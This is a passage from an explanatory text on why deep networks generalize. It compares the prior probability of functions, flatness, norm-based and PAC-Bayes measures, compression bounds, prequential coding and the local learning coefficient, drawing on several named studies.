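For the network with seven binary inputs, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to 10¹⁰ sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed 1/(r·ln 2¹²⁸), a formula with no adjustable constants. The formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and implies that P(f) varies over some 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10¹⁰ can cover only about ten of those orders, so the remainder of the range is extrapolated.

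Counting fails for thousands of images because no labelling ever appears twice. Both groups instead use a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. Random networks approach such a process as their hidden layers become infinitely wide. If z is the list of outputs for the chosen inputs, its density is proportional to

exp(−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z),

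where Σ_ij is the average product of the outputs for inputs i and j over random weights. The exponent has the same form as the squared kernel norm, but Σ comes from the outputs of untrained networks and not from their gradients. The probability of a labelling is the share of this distribution in which every output has the required sign. In the example with w and b, the two outputs have a correlation of 0.6, and the calculation again gives 0.35 and 0.15.

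There is no exact formula for that share with thousands of inputs, so the researchers use expectation propagation, which replaces each condition on a sign with an approximate Gaussian factor. There is no convenient formula for Σ for ResNet-50, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from a sample of randomly initialized networks.

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with direct sampling on ten MNIST images, using 10⁷ draws from each, and found very close agreement. Expectation propagation seemed to overestimate probabilities. On 1,000 inputs, its estimate of ln P(S) differed from another approximation's by less than about 10%. If ln P(S) is −500, a 10% difference changes the probability by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. The bounds change much less because they depend only on ln P(S).

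### Flatness and P(f) in a small network

Zhang and colleagues first compared sharpness with P(f) in the seven-input network, which has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They estimated P(f) from 10⁸ random sets of weights. They also trained the network repeatedly with SGD. Of the resulting functions that were correct on all 128 inputs, they kept the 1,000 most frequent and measured the ε-sharpness of each within a small box around the weights.

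Flatness and P(f) agreed well. The constant functions had both the highest probability and the flattest minima. Most of the other functions gave nearly all inputs the same label, and they fell into two parallel bands according to whether the number of exceptions was even or odd. The largest Hessian eigenvalue gave almost the same results.

This fits the idea that flatness is a local sample of the volume that P(f) measures as a whole. If a function occupies a large part of weight space, the weights at a typical point inside it can usually move some distance in any direction without changing the function. But the experiment covers only functions that occur often enough for their occurrences to be counted, and it had no unseen inputs on which to measure generalization.

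### Networks that fit the data but generalize badly

To test generalization, Zhang and colleagues trained networks that all fitted the same training set S but had very different test errors. They did this by training on S plus an attack set of wrongly labelled images, a method from Wu and colleagues. Networks trained with larger attack sets did worse on new images. The marginal likelihood P(S) is the same for all these networks, so it cannot distinguish them, but P(f) can.

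They reduced both datasets to two classes, using the digits 0–4 against 5–9 for MNIST and cars against cats for CIFAR-10. The training sets had 500 images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and the attack sets ranged from zero images to the size of the training set. With plain SGD, log P(f) correlated closely with test accuracy for a small fully connected network on both datasets and for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Flatness also correlated with accuracy, but with much more scatter. The pattern was the same with 10,000 MNIST images.

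P(f) has an advantage in this comparison because Zhang and colleagues compute it from the labels the network gives to the training and test images together. They don't use the correct test labels, but erratic predictions on the test images directly lower P(f). Sharpness depends only on the training loss, so the test images don't affect it. P(f) is comparable only between networks evaluated on the same images, because adding an image can lower P(f) but never raise it.

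### Changing the optimizer

Zhang and colleagues then trained the fully connected network with Adam and with Entropy-SGD, which adds a term that rewards flatness. Both generalized about as well as plain SGD. The correlation between log P(f) and accuracy barely changed, but the correlation between flatness and accuracy broke down. Measuring flatness by the largest Hessian eigenvalue or the product of the 50 largest did not restore it, nor did training further after the network had fitted the data.

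| Optimizer | Flatness and accuracy | log P(f) and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | correlated, with scatter | closely correlated |
| Full-batch gradient descent | similar to SGD | closely correlated |
| Momentum, Adagrad, RMSProp, Adam, Entropy-SGD | correlation breaks down | closely correlated |

The table describes the fully connected network on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues did not expect this result and do not explain it. Adam, Adagrad and RMSProp adjust the step size for each weight, but momentum and Entropy-SGD do not, so adaptive step sizes cannot fully explain it. The correlation between flatness and generalization also does not depend on the noise from small batches, since it persisted when each step used the full dataset. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Adam weakened the correlation less, although Adam also had difficulty fitting the larger attack sets there. Flatness thus predicts generalization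 under some combinations of optimizer, architecture and data, but researchers cannot yet tell in advance which ones.

### Rescaling a network during training

In another run, Zhang and colleagues tracked sharpness and P(f) while training on 500 MNIST images with no attack set. Both fell until the network fitted the training data at epoch 140. After that, log P(f) stayed constant, while sharpness kept falling along with the cross-entropy loss.

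At epoch 639, they rescaled a layer with α = 5.9, which multiplies the curvature among the next layer's weights by about 35. Sharpness jumped, but P(f) was at first unchanged because the rescaling does not change the function. The gradients were now so steep that the next SGD steps pushed the network to functions that no longer fitted the training data. P(f) rose for a while, because a random displacement tends to land on a function that occupies a large volume of parameter space. The network soon returned to nearly the same function as before, and sharpness fell again. With α = 5.0, sharpness also jumped, but the network kept fitting the data and P(f) did not change.

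The temporary rise shows why P(f) predicts test error only among functions that fit the data. The constant function is among the most probable, but it gets half the examples wrong on a balanced task. The experiment also supports the view that ordinary training seldom reaches the extreme points in Dinh and colleagues' proofs. In a run that continued for 5,000 epochs after a similar rescaling, the sharpness curve eventually looked like a continuation of the curve from before the rescaling. Rescaling is therefore a good test of whether a measure depends on the function alone, but it probably explains little of the scatter in the relationship between flatness and accuracy in networks that have not been rescaled.

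### Large comparisons of generalization measures

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, which they trained while systematically varying common training settings. Some of the measures surprisingly failed. According to Zhang and colleagues, measures based on sharpness did best and clearly outperformed those based on norms.

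This contradicts the results with Adam less directly than it may appear to. Jiang and colleagues' worst-case sharpness accounts for the size of the weights, so it is closer to the rescaling-invariant versions than to the plain measure that Zhang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues also trained only on correct labels, so their networks differed because of the training settings, while the attack sets changed the data. A measure could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

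*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to averaging over experiments. A measure that is always right in nine settings and always wrong in the tenth is right 90% of the time on average, which hides its complete failure in the tenth. The paper examines 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, using 1.6 million ranking evaluations on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings.

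### Path norms under small changes in training

These comparisons mostly concern whether a measure rises or falls. Zhang and Louis also look at the measure's size and how it changes with the amount of data. They focus especially on the path norm, which many researchers regard as the strongest of the norm-based measures. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST and changed only the optimizer or the learning rate.

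| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1, with no consistent direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error hardly differed between the three cases. Zhang and Louis divide the path norm by the square root of the number of training examples, but over this range this accounts for only a 22-fold decrease. Dividing by the margin as well did not remove the differences.

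The path norm also responded inconsistently to harder data. With 10,000 training images and a growing share of wrong labels, changing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reversed the path norm's trend. With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as the share of wrong labels rose. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose with the share of wrong labels. Judged by the path norm, networks trained with SGD and momentum would therefore become simpler as they memorize more errors at the lower learning rate, but more complex at the higher one.

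Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation from linear regression with more features than examples. Suppose the fitting method chooses the coefficients with the smallest ℓ_p norm, (Σ|β_i|^p)^(1/p), and a researcher measures their ℓ_r norm. For p above 1 and at most 2, the measured norm keeps changing in one direction as data are added if r is less than 2(p − 1), and levels off if r is greater. With r = 1.5, it keeps changing when p = 2 but levels off when p = 1.5. The same measure can therefore follow different curves depending on which norm the fitting method minimizes. This result is only an analogy for ResNet-50. Standard ResNets also contain normalization layers, so some of the difference may come from changes in weight size that do not affect the outputs.

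### Telling easy data from hard data

A measure can be stable and still miss what matters. Zhang and Louis demonstrate this with a measure from the PAC-Bayes family, which consists of bounds for networks drawn at random from a distribution. Its formula is

√(‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / √n,

where n is the number of training examples and σ is the width of the random noise added to the weights w. It combines the weight norm with flatness, since a flat minimum allows a larger σ. Many consider it one of the most reliable measures of its kind, and it reacts less to training settings than the path norm does.

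For ResNet-50, this measure had nearly the same value on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 at every training set size, with either Adam or SGD. The actual errors were far apart and fell at different rates, fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10. The bound based on P(S) ranked the three datasets correctly and reproduced the different rates. But it used two-class versions of the datasets, so the comparison is not exact.

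Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier reported the bound for 10,000 training images, also with two classes. Each cell gives the test error, then the bound.

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2.3%, 13.4% | 7.1%, 17.5% | 32.0%, 48.5% |
| Fully connected | 3.1%, 16.9% | 7.0%, 18.8% | 34.1%, 51.8% |

If every labelling were equally likely, P(S) would be 2^(−10,000), or about e^(−6,931), and the bound would be about 50%, no better than guessing. For the fully connected network on MNIST, the bound of 16.9% corresponds to a P(S) of roughly e^(−1,840), so the initialization strongly favours labellings like the true one. The bounds are highest on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three datasets, where they guarantee almost nothing. Both the bounds and the errors rose with the share of wrong labels.

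### Scoring instability

Zhang and Louis compare measures in one unit by taking pairs of runs with nearly equal test error and calculating the median difference in the logarithm of each measure. They trained three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The table gives this median difference for pairs whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point, and the corresponding ratio between the measure's values in two typical runs.

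| Measure | Score | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes measure adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.084 | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 |
| PAC-Bayes measure described above | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Weight norm | 0.895 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialization | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | 65.5 | about 10²⁸ |

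The path norm therefore shifts by several orders of magnitude only in extreme cases, and a typical pair differs by a factor of about three. Zhang and Louis also subtract the difference between runs that vary only in their random seed. They attribute the large difference that remains for many of the unstable measures to the training settings.

The scores need careful interpretation because squaring a measure doubles its score without changing how it ranks networks. A product over many layers also exaggerates small differences. If each of 50 norms triples, for example, their product grows by a factor of about 7 × 10²³. Two networks with the same test error may also make different mistakes, in which case a good measure of the function could reasonably give them different values. The runs that Zhang and Louis construct with growing learning rates are a stricter test because their functions are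 identical at every step.

Stability alone is also a low standard. The parameter count is perfectly stable, yet few people would use it to explain why large networks generalize. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this, and add that the marginal-likelihood bound is stable largely because it does not depend on the training settings. The bound's ability to distinguish between datasets is better evidence for it.

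### How far P(f) belongs to the function

P(f) is the same for all weights that compute f, but it is still a volume in weight space and depends on the initialization. In the example with one weight and one bias, giving w twice the spread of b swaps the probabilities, so that each constant labelling has a probability of about 0.15 and each labelling that separates the inputs about 0.35. P(f) also depends on the architecture, since the constant labellings have probability zero without a bias.

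P(f) avoids the problem of arbitrary coordinates. Changing the coordinates of the weights also transforms the initialization distribution, so the probability of each function stays the same. P(f) still depends on the choice of initialization distribution, where Kristiadi and colleagues had to choose a metric. The choice of distribution is easier to defend, because everyone who trains a network has to make it anyway.

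The choice of weight distribution may matter less in practice than the small example suggests. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that different weight distributions had very little effect on the overall spread of probabilities in the seven-input network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the initial weights by the same number does not change the probabilities of the labellings. But Zhang and colleagues mention that networks with other nonlinearities, such as the hyperbolic tangent, can lose some of the bias towards simple functions when the initial weights vary widely.

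Zhang and Louis showed the role of the architecture by rearranging the pixels of MNIST images. They either applied one fixed rearrangement to every image or shuffled the pixels at random so that no usable pattern remained.

| Network | Pixels | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | original | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | one fixed rearrangement | about 3% | 14.2% |
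| Fully connected | random | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | one fixed rearrangement | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | random | 44–46% | 50.4% |

A fully connected network treats all pixels alike, so a fixed rearrangement of them changes neither P(S) nor the difficulty of the task. A convolutional network relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels, so the rearrangement makes the same labels less probable and harder to learn. A measure that ignored the architecture could not have predicted this difference. P(f) depends on the architecture, which helps it predict generalization but also means that it measures how simple a function is for a particular kind of network, rather than how simple it is in itself.

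### What the Gaussian process leaves out

The Gaussian process used to estimate P(f) and P(S) represents an infinitely wide, untrained network. The estimates therefore leave out the effects of the optimizer, the learning rate, data augmentation and the features a network learns during training, which can strongly affect how fast its error falls with more data. Zhang and Louis discuss these objections and also note that the marginal-likelihood bound applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data, while people use one particular trained network.

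They reply that they use the bound as a reference for testing other measures, not as a final authority. They recommend repeating the tests where feature learning is important. If an invariant measure on the trained weights still tracked the test error there and the Gaussian process no longer did, they would count that as evidence for the weight measure.

A related objection is that a good measure should respond to the optimizer, because optimizers differ in the solutions they select. Zhang and Louis agree that it should respond when the predictions change, but they object to measures that change when the predictions and the test error stay almost the same. They also tested normalized measures and still found reversals, which is their answer to the argument that better normalization has already solved this problem.

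Zhang and colleagues claim that P(f) mainly helps explain why large networks generalize at all, rather than how training choices improve a network that already generalizes. Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise say that common training techniques usually add only a few percentage points of accuracy. The division is reasonable if the effects of training really are that small. But Chizat and colleagues' linearized networks, which could not learn features, scored about 30 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 than their ordinary counterparts. Part of that gap has other causes, but it suggests that learned features can add more than a few points.

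### Networks found by random sampling

One can test the role of P(f) more directly by drawing weights at random, without gradient descent, and keeping the networks that fit the training data. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), Chiang and colleagues argued that one can explain generalization without any bias of gradient descent. Later work on the question includes *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) and *Deep lifts* (2026), which claims in its subtitle that networks can generalize "even with the dumbest optimizer".

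Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared random and SGD-trained networks that all had zero error on small training sets. Making the networks wider improved generalization, which they attribute to SGD rather than the architecture. Making the networks deeper harmed generalization in much the same way for random and trained networks, so they attribute this effect to the architecture.

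P(f) can account for the effect of depth, since the change already appears in randomly drawn weights, but not for the benefit of width. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect P(f) to vary little with the number of parameters once a network can express nearly every function, which agrees with what Peleg and Hein found for random networks. The improvement from width in trained networks must therefore come from SGD favoring different functions among those that fit the data. This limits the claim that SGD finds functions in proportion to P(f), at least with little data. Farhang and colleagues' results also suggest this limit, since small networks found by random sampling and by gradient descent differed in average accuracy even when their margins matched.

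Random sampling soon becomes impossible as the training set grows. For the 10,000 MNIST images, P(S) is e^(−1,840), far too small for sampling ever to find weights that fit. Experiments of this kind therefore cannot determine how much SGD contributes in networks of ordinary size.

### Volumes around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate this probability for an actual trained network. They define the region to be measured using the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original network's predictions and those of a network with changed weights, rather than the training loss. The region therefore contains weights that preserve the network's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. They also connect the result to minimum description length.

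This kind of estimate can in principle include features the network learned in training, which the Gaussian process leaves out. But a volume measured outwards from one set of weights may miss other regions that compute the same function. A network with two hidden layers, each with 40 different units, has about 7 × 10⁹⁵ copies that differ only in the order of the units. Omitting these copies shifts the log probability by the same amount for all such networks, so it does not affect their ranking.

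Rescaling is a more serious difficulty. In the two-weight network, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the density of a standard bell curve is about e⁴⁹ times lower at the second point. An estimate of P(f) that covers only a small neighbourhood of the weights would therefore be far lower at the second point, even though P(f) is the same for both.

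## Compressed weights and the description length of the function

If the weights that preserve a network's behaviour make up a fraction 2^(−k) of weight space, it takes about k bits to single out that region. A more direct way to get a number of bits is to compress the trained weights and measure the size of the result. Engineers routinely compress weights to reduce the memory and computation a network needs. They round the weights to fewer levels (quantization), delete some of them (pruning), or replace large matrices with products of smaller ones (factorization).

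### An upper limit only

The architecture and the compressed weights are enough to reconstruct the function. If the compressed weights take k bits, and a program that unpacks them and runs the network takes a bits, then, up to a constant that depends on the programming language,

K(f) ≤ k + a.

Like Hinton and van Camp's message length, the compressed size is only an upper bound on the function's description length. A much shorter program that looks nothing like the network may compute the same function, and the compressor may have missed a pattern in the weights. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* that one can approximate Kolmogorov complexity only from above.

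Most practical compression also changes some outputs, and the limit then applies to the compressed network's function. On a finite sample, a list of exceptions can restore the original labels. If compression changes 100 of 10,000 two-class labels, the list adds about 800 bits.

### A seed, unused units and the order of units

Suppose a program fills a network with a million 32-bit weights using a pseudo-random generator, which turns a 64-bit seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The weights take up 32 million bits, and ordinary compression software would barely shrink them. But the seed, the generator and the architecture are enough to reproduce every weight exactly, so both the weights and the function have a short description. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues describe randomly initialized weights as highly complex because they lack structure, which is correct for truly random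 numbers but not for numbers computed from a seed.

The same argument applies to trained weights if training is deterministic. Someone who already has the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images needs only the labels, the training program and the seed to reproduce the weights. The labels take about 166,000 bits, however large the network is.

Hidden units with random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero create a different gap between the size of the compressed weights and the description length of the function. A thousand such units, each with a thousand incoming weights, add 32 million bits at 32 bits per weight. If the weights are truly random, lossless compression can't shrink them much. The units contribute nothing to the output, so the function and its description length stay the same.

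A compressor that preserves only the function can delete these units. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, gives an efficient algorithm that reduces any network with one hidden layer of hyperbolic tangent units to the smallest number of units that computes exactly the same function. It removes units whose incoming or outgoing weights are zero, and merges units whose incoming weights and biases are equal or opposite. For example, it reduces the three units in

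2tanh(x + 1) + 3tanh(−x − 1) + tanh(0·x + 0.5)

to −tanh(x + 1) plus a constant of about 0.46, because the hyperbolic tangent satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Exact redundancy of this kind is rare among all possible weights, so Farrugia-Roberts also considers networks that are close to a smaller one. Deciding whether a network with at most r effective units lies within a given distance of the trained weights is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. A fast greedy method gives an upper limit on the minimum number of effective units.

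The order of the hidden units also takes up bits without affecting the function. A layer of 1,000 different units has 1,000! possible orders, and specifying one of them takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. A code that stores the weight matrix row by row includes this information. Sorting the units by a fixed rule before compression can save those bits. The saving is small, because the weights of an MNIST network with such a layer take up 25 million bits at full precision. It is also the same for every network with that many distinct units, whereas the number of unused units can differ between networks.

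### Compression bounds on test error

Researchers can use a code for networks to define P(f) in McAllester's bound. If they fix the code before seeing the training data, and no codeword is the beginning of another, they can assign probability 2^(−k) to a network with a k-bit codeword. In the bound for networks that fit every training example, ln(1/P(f)) then becomes k ln 2.

To guarantee an error below 10% from 50,000 examples with δ = 0.01, the whole network must fit into about 7,200 bits. A million weights at 4 bits each take 4 million bits, which raises the bound above 5,000%, so ordinary quantization does not compress the network nearly enough.

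Such severe compression usually causes errors on the training set, so researchers need a version of the bound that allows for them. For m training examples, it is

test error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

Compressing the network further reduces the second term but tends to increase the first. The bound applies to the compressed network and is informative about the original only if the two give similar outputs.

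*Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach* (Arora, Ge et al., 2018) derived generalization bounds by compression. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou et al., 2019) then obtained bounds on error below 100%, which is what "non-vacuous" means. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) obtained much tighter bounds by training networks in a small number of random directions and quantizing the result. Later work extended the approach to large language models.

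Zhang and Louis dispute that the tightness of Lotfi and colleagues' bound explains generalization. When they separated the bound's two terms, they found that the first, the training error of the quantized network, was large and rose towards that network's test error as the training set grew. The bound was therefore close to the test error mainly because the training error was. Zhang and Louis argue that the bound measures the quality of the compression scheme more than the generalization of the original network, which typically has a training error near zero.

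The complexity term also behaved oddly. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which plays the role of k ln 2, hardly changed with the size of the training set on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, this was true with both 3,500 and 10,000 trained directions. This is probably because a fixed number of directions, each stored with a few bits, takes up about the same space whatever the data are. The bound's second term still shrinks as data are added, because it is divided by m, but it shrinks at the same rate for easy and hard tasks.

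The theorem still holds despite this criticism. A network described by few bits can fit a small dataset but not a large one, so its training error should rise to meet its test error as the dataset grows, as it does for small models in classical statistics. This conventional explanation accounts for the quantized network's good generalization, but it is unclear how far it applies to the original network.

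The seed example is an extreme case of how a tight bound may explain very little. An untrained network generated from a 64-bit seed has k = 64, if the architecture and generator are fixed in advance. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, its test error is at most 2.2 percentage points above its training error, but on ten balanced classes both errors are likely to be around 90%.

### Sending the labels one at a time

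Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", measures compression without storing the weights at all. The sender and receiver both have the inputs and agree on a learning algorithm, including its random seed. The sender transmits the first label using the untrained network's predicted probabilities. Both sides then train on that example and use the updated network to encode the second label, and so on. A label to which the current network gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so the total length is

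−Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i, examples 1 to i − 1).

The receiver gets the trained network by repeating the sender's training. In practice, retraining after every label takes too much compute, so researchers send labels in blocks and retrain between blocks.

Storing the weights takes a lot of space by comparison. The CIFAR-10 labels take up only 166,000 bits uncompressed, so a million weights at one bit each need six times as much space as the labels they are supposed to compress. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier compared prequential codes with variational codes for the weights, the kind Hinton and van Camp proposed, and found that the prequential codes compressed the labels much better.

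The length of a prequential code depends on the learner and the data, not only on the function the learner ends up with. Suppose the possible labels are A and B, and all 1,000 labels in a dataset are A. One learner, having seen i labels, a of them A, predicts that the next label is A with probability (a + 1)/(i + 2). Its code for the whole sequence is log₂ 1,001, or about 10, bits long. Another learner gives A and B equal probability for the first 999 examples and then gives A a probability of 1, so its code is 999 bits long, even though both learners end up predicting A for every input.

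If the labels alternate between A and B, the learner that counts labels needs about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 bits of the raw labels. A learner that keeps separate counts for odd and even positions needs about 18 bits. The labels follow the same simple rule in both cases, but only the second learner can learn it.

For a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly, the product of the probabilities in the sum is the marginal likelihood, so the code length is −log₂ P(S). The fully connected network's P(S) of about e^(−1,840) on 10,000 MNIST images gives a code of roughly 2,650 bits, about a quarter the length of the raw two-class labels.

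Rescaling a network after training cannot affect its prequential code length, since the code uses only the predictions made during training, but rescaling the initial weights can affect it by changing how training proceeds. The code length is a sum of losses on examples the network has not yet trained on. A short code is therefore direct evidence that the learner generalizes well from small amounts of data, but it does not explain why.

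### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

In their flat-minima argument, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber counted the bits needed to specify weights to a given precision, but the result depended on how the weights were scaled. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. It avoids the dependence on scaling by measuring how the volume of parameter settings with near-minimal loss changes as the loss tolerance shrinks.

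Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the weights near a minimum w* at which the loss is within ε of its value at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, their volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1),

where m is a positive integer, often 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If m = 1, halving an already small tolerance takes λ extra bits.

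| Loss near the minimum, with two weights | Volume | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | proportional to ε | 1 |
| 100w₁² + w₂² | proportional to ε, but a tenth as large | 1 |
| w₁² | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

Greater curvature reduces the constant c but does not change λ. Redundancy in the weights lowers λ, which is always d/2 in a model with d weights and no redundancy.

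A smooth, invertible change of coordinates also preserves λ. It multiplies small volumes near w* by a factor that may vary from point to point but stays between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The new volume therefore lies between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε) and shrinks with the same exponent. In the two-weight ReLU network, the low-loss strip around the hyperbola θ1θ2 = 1 is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but its width is proportional to √ε at both points, so λ is 1/2 at both. As Lau and colleagues emphasize, this invariance holds only in the limit of small ε. The volume at any particular tolerance changes.

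Even so, the local learning coefficient is a parameter-space measure. Suppose a model computes w₁w₂²x and the correct output is always zero, giving a squared-error loss of w₁²w₂⁴. The weights (0, 1) and (0, 0) both compute the zero function, but λ is 1/2 at the first and 1/4 at the second. Taking the smallest λ over all weights that compute a function would remove this ambiguity, much as representation cost does for the weight norm. The result would still depend on the architecture and the distribution of inputs.

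Unused hidden units add little to λ. Under squared error, adding a unit with a thousand random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero raises λ by at most 1/2. Changes to the incoming weights do not affect the network's output while the outgoing weight is zero, so only the outgoing weight needs to be precise.

A low coefficient does not guarantee a simple function in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity. Lau and colleagues show this with a one-weight model that computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model changes little as w varies near 0, so the lookup table has λ = 1/16, while the identity function, at w = 1, has λ = 1/2. They consider the example contrived, because a real network's weights determine how it computes rather than just mixing two ready-made functions. But they accept the criticism, which they attribute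 to Skalse, that a bias towards a low coefficient cannot by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions.

### From the coefficient to a code

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the learning coefficient to description length. They construct a code in which the sender first specifies a probability distribution that the network can represent and then encodes n data points with it. Distributions that occupy a large volume of weight space get short codewords. The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, since n examples cannot justify a finer distinction, and a coarser one would lengthen the encoding of the data. Compared with a code based on the true distribution, the excess length is

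λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded.

For a network with a million weights and a million data points, this leading term is about 10 million bits if the weights have no redundancy, but about 10,000 bits if λ is 500. The theorem assumes independent data, a finite set of outcomes, and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is a serious limitation for language, though one can treat separate blocks of text as independent examples.

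They also give an informal argument about quantization. Rounding divides weight space into cells of width h. If the volume of a cell, h^d, must not exceed that of the low-loss region, then each weight needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits. This argument compares only volumes, and a cell with less volume than a long, narrow region can still extend beyond it.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers cannot calculate λ for a large network, so they estimate it by sampling. Lau and colleagues draw weights w near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where β sets how strongly the loss matters and γ sets how strongly the samples are pulled towards w*. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss from w* to the samples. The estimates were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the theoretical value is known. In ResNet-18 networks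 trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy.

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less. This number increased with the estimated coefficient, and the relationship was close to linear over selected ranges of checkpoints (R² of at least 0.98).

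The fit is impressive but less informative than it looks, because both quantities rise during training. Almost any quantity that grows steadily over that period might fit well, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of levels against training steps gives similar curves. A stronger test would compare networks with different coefficients at the same stage of training.

Other forms of compression gave weaker support:

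| Change to the weights | Relation to a higher estimated coefficient |
|---|---|
| Factorization | mostly less compressible, but flat late in training for the largest model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | mostly less tolerance, as expected |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | no simple pattern |
| Pruning of attention heads | curves too irregular to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the results for equal noise reflect changes in the size of the weights during training.

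The estimates of λ are also uncertain. They were in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic. With λ = 500, a billion weights and ε = 0.5, their formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas rounding each weight to just two levels takes one bit. The experiments therefore support the predicted direction of the relationship but not its size.

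The pull towards w* may partly explain the low estimates. If the loss is approximately quadratic and sampling is exact, each direction with curvature h contributes ½·h/(h + γ/(nβ)), which approaches 1/2 only when h is much larger than γ/(nβ). With Urdshals and colleagues' settings, γ/(nβ) is 10, so the estimate for the two-weight network would be about 0.08 at (1, 1) and 0.45 at (10, 0.1), although λ is 1/2 at both points.

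Suitable preconditioning, which adapts the sampler's steps to each weight, can make the estimator less sensitive to rescaling. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that, with such preconditioning, the estimate for ReLU networks stayed the same, up to statistical error, as the rescaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. Urdshals and colleagues compare estimates only between checkpoints of the same model with the same settings, hoping that any distortion is similar throughout.

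### Patterns in quantized weights

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues look for patterns in the weights, whether or not those patterns affect the loss. Their method rounds each weight to a whole number, usually with 8 bits, and separates the binary digits by position into bit-planes. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so it contributes 1, 1, 0 and 1 to four successive planes. The method then divides each plane into 4-by-4 blocks and looks up each block's complexity in a table compiled by running huge numbers of very small programs. A block counts as simple if many of these programs produce it. Repeats of a block add only the logarithm of its number of occurrences to the total.

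The reported figure is the ratio of this result to the same estimate for random weights. In fully connected networks trained on FashionMNIST, the ratio fell and test accuracy rose as the training set grew. The ratio reached about 5% in the largest network. It rose again when a network began to overfit. In 100 pretrained image models, the reduction appeared in the most significant bit-planes, while the lowest planes looked random. This matched the effect of quantization on five ImageNet models, which lost little accuracy when their weights were rounded to between 4 and 6 bits.

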